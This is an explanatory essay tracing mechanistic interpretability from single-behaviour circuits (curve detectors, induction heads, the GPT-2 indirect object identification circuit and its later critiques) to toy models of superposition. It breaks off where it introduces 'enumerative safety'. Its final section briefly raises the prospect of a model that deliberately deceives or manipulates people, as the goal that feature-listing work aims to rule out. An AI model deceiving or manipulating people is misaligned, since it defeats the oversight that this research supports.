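# From Circuits to Sparse Dictionary Features: How Interpretability Changed What It Studied, 2022–2024

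## Explaining one behaviour at a time: circuits before and during 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internals. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well at a task such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The result is a working program whose rules nobody wrote and people cannot simply read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the field's work to recovering readable source code from a compiled file.

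Until 2022, interpretability researchers usually tried to explain one behaviour at a time by finding the parts of the network that produced it. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups moved to trying to list everything a model represents, using a tool called the sparse autoencoder. They began with small models and later studied some of the largest in commercial use. The change grew out of both the achievements and the limits of the earlier approach.

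### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is given a higher probability of coming next.

The smallest unit of many layers is the neuron, which outputs a single number. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a larger part of the network outputs on a given input. The activation of a layer of 500 neurons is a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point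 in 500-dimensional space.

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, which first turn each token into a list of numbers. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to one another only through it. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

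Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. A head "attends" to the tokens from which it draws the most information. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and processes the numbers at each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

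### Curve detectors and other early targets

The field's vocabulary and its early habits in choosing what to study come from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They proposed that the basic unit of such a network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In most of their examples, the direction is a single neuron. Weights connect features in one layer to features in the next, and a circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. They also suggested that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they called their evidence for this anecdotal.

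Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the neurons cover the full circle. Curve detectors were a strategic choice. Most researchers accepted that networks contain simple edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain neurons for ears or faces, and curve detectors fall between the two. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, explains that researchers disagreed over whether networks consist of meaningful features at all, and that if every neuron were meaningful, it might be possible to reverse engineer a network completely.

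Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses. Images generated to excite a neuron as much as possible contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. Synthetic curves produce the expected responses. As an image rotates, one neuron's activation falls and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. The other three arguments concern the circuit. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights on that input follow the line of a curve, and are positive where the orientations agree and negative where they oppose. Neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand according to this reading and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. These arguments don't rule out a rare second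 cause of activation, as the researchers conceded, but they provide a lot of varied evidence about one small family of neurons.

The series, published in the online journal Distill, covers several other targets more briefly. One is an unexpected family of neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, apparently as a clue to the edges of objects. Another is a circuit across four layers that handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate, mutually inhibiting pathways before merging them. The series also includes an overview that sorts all the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups, so the idea of a complete inventory is older than the sparse autoencoder.

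Many neurons did not fit the scheme. One, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle visual similarity among these and found none. The neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic neurons, which respond to one thing. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing circuits because the meaning of a connection depends on the meanings of both neurons it joins. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot consider one by one.

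The same network contained a hint about where such neurons come from. One layer has a neuron that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers guessed that this saves neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. They named this superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions.

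### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the approach to language by studying small transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success understanding them. In the two-layer models, they found a circuit they named the induction head.

If the current token occurred earlier in the text, the induction circuit predicts the token that followed it then. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat". The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the later head attends to the position of "sat", because the previous token recorded there matches the current one, and raises the logit of "sat". The circuit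 works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text.

The researchers found this behaviour while taking a small model apart, rather than choosing it in advance. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then examined how much of the in-context learning in larger models it accounts for. The paper defined in-context learning as models predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

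Across dozens of models, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference in error used to measure it went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot build induction heads, developed little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use information about the preceding token, one-layer models developed in-context learning too, as the hypothesis predicts.

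The most direct evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning came from removing heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to depend on the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from the largest models, and they reasonably rated their evidence there as correlational. The mechanism was therefore plausible in the models people used, but well established only in small ones.

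### One case worked through: whom did John give the drink to?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a behaviour involving ordinary English in GPT-2 small, a small but real language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. They chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and a short procedure solves it: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They therefore had a candidate explanation from the start. This surely helped the project, but it is also a reason to be cautious about generalising its success to behaviours that have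 no such procedure.

They built test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

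To find the heads that matter, they used activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, then on a corrupted one with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", so that no name was the obvious answer. They then ran the original sentence again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the corrupted run and let the rest of the model recompute. A larger fall in the logit difference indicated that the head contributed more to the choice of name.

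A head can influence the answer directly or through other heads, and plain patching does not separate the two effects. So Wang and colleagues refined it into path patching, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen recipient and holds the other heads at their original values. They used it to look for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

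| Class | Heads | Role in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly minor; take over the copying if the name movers are gone |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Register that a name has occurred before, and where |
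| Induction | 4 | Register the same repetition by the induction mechanism |
| Previous token | 2 | Supply the induction heads with the preceding token |

Separate experiments tested each proposed role. For example, if name movers copy names, then passing a name through a name mover's weights should give that name one of the highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

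Beyond the three-step recipe, the researchers found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. When they patched in outputs from sentences where one or both were scrambled or reversed, the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *T*. Here *P* is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *T* is the same for the name's identity, with 0 for an unrelated name. So the model depends more on where the first "John" appeared than on the name itself. The induction heads were also surprising, because they were known for predicting repeated tokens, but here their output marked a position.

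Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check for missed copies, they knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

### Three tests and their results

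A diagram of 26 heads can look convincing and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for judging it. All three depend on knocking out heads, which means replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to choose but keeps what is common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next. The average logit difference is *F*(*M*) for the full model and *F*(*C*) for the circuit alone, with every head outside it knocked out.

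Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Knocking out any set of heads *K* should then affect the circuit and the model similarly, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should stay small. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximise the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails this test, because the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits. The sets that revealed this mixed heads from several classes in no pattern that the researchers could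 interpret.

Minimality requires that each head be needed. For every head, there was a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, and some heads only just met it.

Completeness is the most informative of the three. A version of the circuit without backup or negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness as the full circuit, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

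If the model works by detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a short remark about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands over his gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" in the same place instead did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

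### How the circuit has held up

Indirect object identification became the standard test case, so other groups have examined its circuit unusually closely. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed the 87% score using other reasonable procedures. When they cut individual connections between heads instead of replacing whole outputs, the median score rose well above 100%, as if the circuit did the task better than the model. Using values from single corrupted sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Even with the procedure fixed, results varied enormously between sentences. They argue that the knockout method partly defines the task. Setting outputs to zero also disables the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, so a circuit must include that mechanism to score well, whereas averaging leaves it working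 even if the circuit omits it.

The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's choices with GPT-2 small's sentence by sentence. The circuit agrees 99.5% of the time when the model picks the right name. The model picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of sentences, and on those the circuit agrees only 15.2% of the time and otherwise gives the correct answer. It therefore describes how one could do the task better than it describes everything GPT-2 small does on it. Much of the shortfall came from omitted heads. Restoring 63 selected head-position combinations raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh sentences, with almost no loss elsewhere.

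In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenged the assumption that a task has only one circuit. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can each do the task alone, penalising the reuse of connections already found. Two of the resulting sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, share 96, and each picks the right name every time. When either set is removed, the rest of the model is right about 46% of the time, no better than chance. A circuit found by such methods is therefore one of several possible mechanisms sufficient for the task.

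These studies have weakened the claim that the 26 heads are *the* explanation of the behaviour, but none contradicts the roles that Wang and colleagues reported for the name movers or the S-inhibition heads.

### What a study of one behaviour leaves out

At its best, this approach lets researchers say which parts of a model cause a behaviour and what each contributes, and predict what will happen when they change one. Work of this kind continued after 2022. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the patching search. On a task about comparing years, its algorithm kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Others later built circuits out of the features that sparse autoencoders learn. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses criteria from Wang and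 colleagues to evaluate circuits.

Automation speeds up the search, but people still choose which behaviour to explain. In the usual routine, as Conmy and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, choose a measure of success, decide how finely to divide the network, and patch until only the necessary parts remain. They favour sharply defined behaviours because the circuits are easier to interpret. The field worked on single tasks because explaining what a language model does on all its inputs was, according to Conmy and colleagues, intractable at the time.

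One large omission is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left them running throughout and explained only attention heads. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference dropped from about 3.5 to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. Those layers do something essential for the task that the diagram leaves out. Elhage and colleagues had already written that the clearest way forward on MLP layers would need individually interpretable neurons, and they had found few. A researcher who traces a behaviour into an MLP layer with polysemantic neurons finds units whose activation might mean any of several things.

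Studying one behaviour at a time also misses every behaviour that nobody thought to pick. Researchers can collect prompts only for behaviours that someone has already noticed, and good targets are tidy tasks with a known right answer. The method therefore can't be used to study unknown capabilities until someone notices them. Elhage and colleagues motivated their work by pointing out that developers and users keep discovering such capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model's training.

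## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Olah and colleagues named superposition in 2020 as a guess about why one layer of InceptionV1 spread its car feature over neurons that detected dogs. They couldn't check the guess by counting features, because nobody had a full list of the features in that layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features were all known in advance. They asked whether ordinary training ever produces a network that represents more features than it has dimensions and, if so, under what conditions. Several of them had worked on induction heads at Anthropic, but here they were studying how networks represent features rather than explaining a behaviour.

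### The hypothesis and its origins

A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions. If features use such directions, a later layer can read each one without interference from the others. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use almost perpendicular directions, because there are far more of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n* if every pair can overlap by up to a small fixed amount.

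Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings for all the features that overlap with it shift slightly. Interference matters less if features are sparse, with each absent from most inputs, because then few are active at once. On the superposition hypothesis, a trained network works like a noisy, compressed version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons are then unavoidable, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

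The idea had precedents. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from which words occur together. A word like "tie" has one embedding but several senses, such as a garment and a drawn match. They argued that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings its senses would have had separately, with more weight on the more common senses. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into single invented words and learned embeddings for the invented words. For ten pairs, these embeddings pointed in nearly the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 is a perfect match).

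Arora and colleagues also recovered word senses using sparse coding, a method that looks for a set of directions and rebuilds each data point from only a few of them. They found about 2,000 usable directions in 300-dimensional embeddings and described each word with at most five. For "tie", one direction lay near "trousers" and "blouse" and another near "scoreline" and "equaliser". The method also mistakenly assigned "tie" a direction near "operatic" and "soprano".

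Compressed sensing gives a reason to think that such storage can work. It recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the whole list. This is normally impossible, but if only *k* of the *n* numbers are nonzero, on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements are enough. However, the recovery procedure solves an optimisation problem for each list, whereas a network layer can only take weighted sums and apply a simple function to them. It was therefore an open question whether a network could do something similar, and whether it would learn to do so in training.

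### The data, the two models and the loss

Each artificial input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature's value *x*ᵢ is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The values stand for the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. High sparsity imitates real text, in which most tokens do not, for instance, refer to Martin Luther King.

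The network has to squeeze the *n* values into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild the original list. It compresses by *h* = *Wx*, where *W* is a table of weights with one column *W*ᵢ for each feature. That column is the feature's direction in the *m*-dimensional space. To rebuild the list, the network measures how far *h* points along each feature's direction and adds an adjustable constant, the bias *b*. Elhage and colleagues compared two versions:

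- the linear model, *x*′ = *W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*
- the ReLU model, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance *I*ᵢ and added up over features and inputs:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is useful to a network that tells dog breeds apart.

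In the first experiment, the models had to compress 20 features, each less important than the last, into five dimensions. The linear model always kept the five most important features, gave each its own perpendicular direction, and output the average value for the other 15. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model stored more of them. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and at high sparsity all the features did.

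A smaller case with five features and two dimensions is easier to picture. With dense features, the ReLU model stored two at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% zeros, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Why one ReLU changes the result

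For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks, which shows that training in effect minimises

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

Here ‖*W*ᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction, which is 1 for a fully represented feature and 0 for an ignored one. The first sum is the loss from features left out. The second is the loss from interference, and it grows with the overlap *W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ between two directions, which is zero only if they are perpendicular. Once all the perpendicular directions are in use, the linear model can never gain more from representing another feature than it loses to interference, however sparse the features are.

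In the ReLU model, the loss depends on how many features are active together. An input with *k* particular features active and the rest at zero has probability (1 − *S*)ᵏ*S*ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so when *S* is close to 1, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with at most one active feature. If only feature *i* is active, at full strength, its interference with feature *j* adds *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)² to the loss. If the two features' directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their overlap is negative, and with a bias of zero the ReLU removes the interference completely. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it weakens the readings of active features.

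In the simplest case, two equally important features, each active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, have to share one dimension. The network can keep the first and always predict the average value of the second, which is *p*/2. Or it can store both in opposite directions with a bias of zero, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). With *p* = 0.1, the two strategies handle each kind of input as follows.

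| Input | Output if it keeps one | Squared error | Output if it stores both | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.05) | 0.0025 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.05) | 0.2025 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.05) | 0.2025 | (0.3, 0) | 0.5 |

If the network stores only one feature, its average squared error is the variance of the other. The average of *x*₂² is *p*/3 and the square of *x*₂'s average is *p*²/4, so the error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Storing both features causes no error unless both are active, which happens with probability *p*². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the average squared error is *p*²/3. Storing both gives the lower error whenever *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the error is about 0.031 with one feature stored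 and 0.003 with both. At *p* = 0.01, storing one gives about 99 times the error of storing both.

Without the ReLU, storing both features would turn the input (0.8, 0) into (0.8, −0.8). Even with the best biases, the linear model's loss would be exactly twice its loss from storing only one feature, however rare the features are. Shortening the two directions can reduce the loss to that of storing one feature, but no lower.

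The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) analyzes a variant in which each feature is either 0 or 1. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while the best linear readout never recovers more than half. Researchers often test whether a layer represents a feature by training a linear classifier on the layer's activations. A poor score therefore does not prove that the feature is missing.

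### Sharp boundaries between three outcomes

To map when features share a dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU models with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were active from 100% of inputs down to 1%. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest.

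The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it in the same dimension as the first, pointing the opposite way. The features shared the dimension only when they were sparse, and they had to be sparser if they differed in importance. In the illustration above, if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a lower loss only when *p* is below 0.16. Calculating the loss of each arrangement gave a similar map of the outcomes. The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a phase change, like that between ice and water.

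Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main results and published comments alongside the paper. Their replications support the central finding, but the details of the map depend on the set-up. The Redwood group found that the map looks quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly for the case without biases and found a fourth state, in which both features point the same way and the network stores a blend of the two. This can happen when both features are important and often active. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly where the original map had suggested a jump.

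### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then gave a ReLU model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions is roughly the number of features stored, and 30 divided by that sum is the number of dimensions per feature. This figure stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling steadily as the features became sparser, because the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

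To examine features one at a time, they defined the dimensionality of feature *i* as

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction *W*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much else lies along the same direction, counting the feature itself. In an opposite pair this gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each of the other two directions has an overlap of −1/2, which contributes 1/4 when squared, so the result is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at a few such fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape.

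| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Most of these shapes also solve the classic physics problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. Each group of features occupies dimensions perpendicular to those of every other group, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group.

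Elhage and colleagues suspected that this structure was partly a quirk of their model, and later work supports this suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different loss tends to put features into one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. They also report that correlated features can produce clusters and rings.

The experiments on correlation may be more relevant to real networks, where features are rarely independent. Features that always occurred together ended up perpendicular if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With still less room, they merged into one. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where their interference is harmless. This fits Olah and colleagues' guess about cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

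### Computing absolute values with too few neurons

So far the network only stored features and read them back. Its compressed layer also had no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating all the directions together leaves the outputs unchanged, so none of the *m* numbers has a special status. To study neurons, and to find out whether a network can calculate with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues changed the task. Inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. The hidden layer had its own ReLU, and the weights into it and out of it were independent:

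*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x*), *y*′ = ReLU(*W*₂*h* + *b*)

The obvious way to compute |*x*| takes two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). At that rate, 40 neurons would cover only 20 of the 100 features.

When the features were always active, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active on 10% of inputs, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled many of the less important features, while others remained dedicated to important ones. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, but the network still approximated the absolute values usefully, so it was computing with features in superposition as well as storing them.

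In one network with a moderate amount of sharing, the researchers worked out most of the mechanism. A typical shared neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and an error of only 1/4 to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but an error of 4 to B's. A second neuron corrects this larger error by responding to positive values of A and pushing B's output below zero, so that the final ReLU sets it to zero. The important feature, A, therefore receives little interference, and B receives most of it.

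Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly always came from its main feature, while its weaker activations came from a mixture of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models. Judging what a neuron does from only the inputs that activate it most can therefore be misleading.

Later work suggests that computing in superposition is harder than storing in it, and that training doesn't always find it. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that have to compute many outputs of the form "feature A and feature B are both active". If few features are active at once, the width a layer needs to store these outputs grows only with the logarithm of their number. But a fixed-depth network design that can compute any chosen set of them needs a width of at least about the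 square root of their number. A layer could therefore store many more features than it could have computed itself.

Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about when training produces computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed a little of each feature into the others' targets. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task with the usual squared error, and the network handled half the features and ignored the others. It spread the computation across neurons, with five to seven for each feature,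 only when they penalized large errors more heavily, for instance by using the fourth power. So the absolute-value experiment shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it does so elsewhere depends on the task and the loss.

### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues thought it likely that real networks have superposition and contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure that real networks would show the toy model's geometric shapes or its sudden jumps between shapes during training. Their evidence about real networks was indirect. For instance, the first MLP layer of a transformer is full of polysemantic neurons. If that layer distinguishes the meanings of a token such as "die" in English, German and Dutch, its features would be very sparse, and the toy model predicts that very sparse features share neurons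 heavily.

They also thought the link between superposition and adversarial examples might carry over to ordinary networks. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause large errors. The toy model's vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once. Shi and colleagues conclude that later controlled experiments support this mechanism, but that nobody has established how much it contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary deep networks.

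*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of superposition in real language models. In seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features, each from the activations of only a few neurons. In early layers, many neurons responded to long lists of unrelated word sequences. No single neuron picked out a phrase like "social security", but a combination of several did. The first quarter of the MLP layers also tended to have large weights and negative biases, as toy networks in superposition do. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. This division is roughly what the theory predicts, because specific phrases are numerous and rare. However, Gurnee and colleagues could not prove that any neuron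 was monosemantic.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, made a more quantitative comparison using the last step of a language model, which turns the residual stream into logits and has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If tokens count as features, more than 50,000 features share at most a few thousand dimensions. They concluded that four families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, represent all the tokens with overlapping directions. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of dimensions *m* grew, as expected for many directions spread out almost evenly. Their version of the toy model predicts that the loss should also fall as 1/*m* to the power 1, and the fitted power was 0.91 ± 0.04.

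This is good evidence of superposition at the output step, where the features are known in advance because they are the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers, where nobody knows what the features are, and there are other explanations of how loss falls with size.

For those middle layers, the evidence comes mostly from sparse autoencoders. Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary before training it, so extracting millions of features does not by itself show that the model uses millions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that autoencoders have settled the matter because researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score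 almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The inputs that features respond to and the effects of changing those features are better evidence than the number of features.

Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition either, because they can arise in other ways. A network with a dimension for every feature can still use perpendicular directions that each span several neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that chance at the start of training can assign several features to one neuron even when there are enough neurons for every feature. No one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls superposition an initial theory that "may yet be disproven" and compares it to caloric theory, the old and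 useful idea that heat is a fluid. Given the results on the output step, that seems too sceptical about whether superposition occurs, but fair about how much it explains.

It is also unclear how many features a real layer holds. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two requirements that are often conflated: that each feature has a direction, and that the next layer can read it off with a weighted sum. Meeting both for every combination of *k* active features requires a width that grows nearly with the square of *k*, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer could therefore hold a very large number of features if few were active at a time. In the toy model, by contrast, every feature is active with the same fixed probability, so adding features also increases the number active at once, and doubling the dimensions only doubled the number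 of features stored. Which case is closer to a language model depends on how often its features are active, which researchers can't measure without first finding the features.

Finally, some of the overlap between features in a language model may be information that the model uses. In most of the toy experiments, the features were independent, and any overlap between them was noise for the ReLU to remove. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points to a long tradition of research in which related concepts have similar directions, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of overlap for a small set of features that people had rated.

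## The argument for listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* explains why Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition. They hoped that researchers could one day say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Circuits for selected behaviours can't support such a claim, because they leave out all other behaviours. Elhage and colleagues thought the most promising way to support it was to identify every feature in the model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) called this ambition "enumerative safety" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

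### From "never" to a complete list

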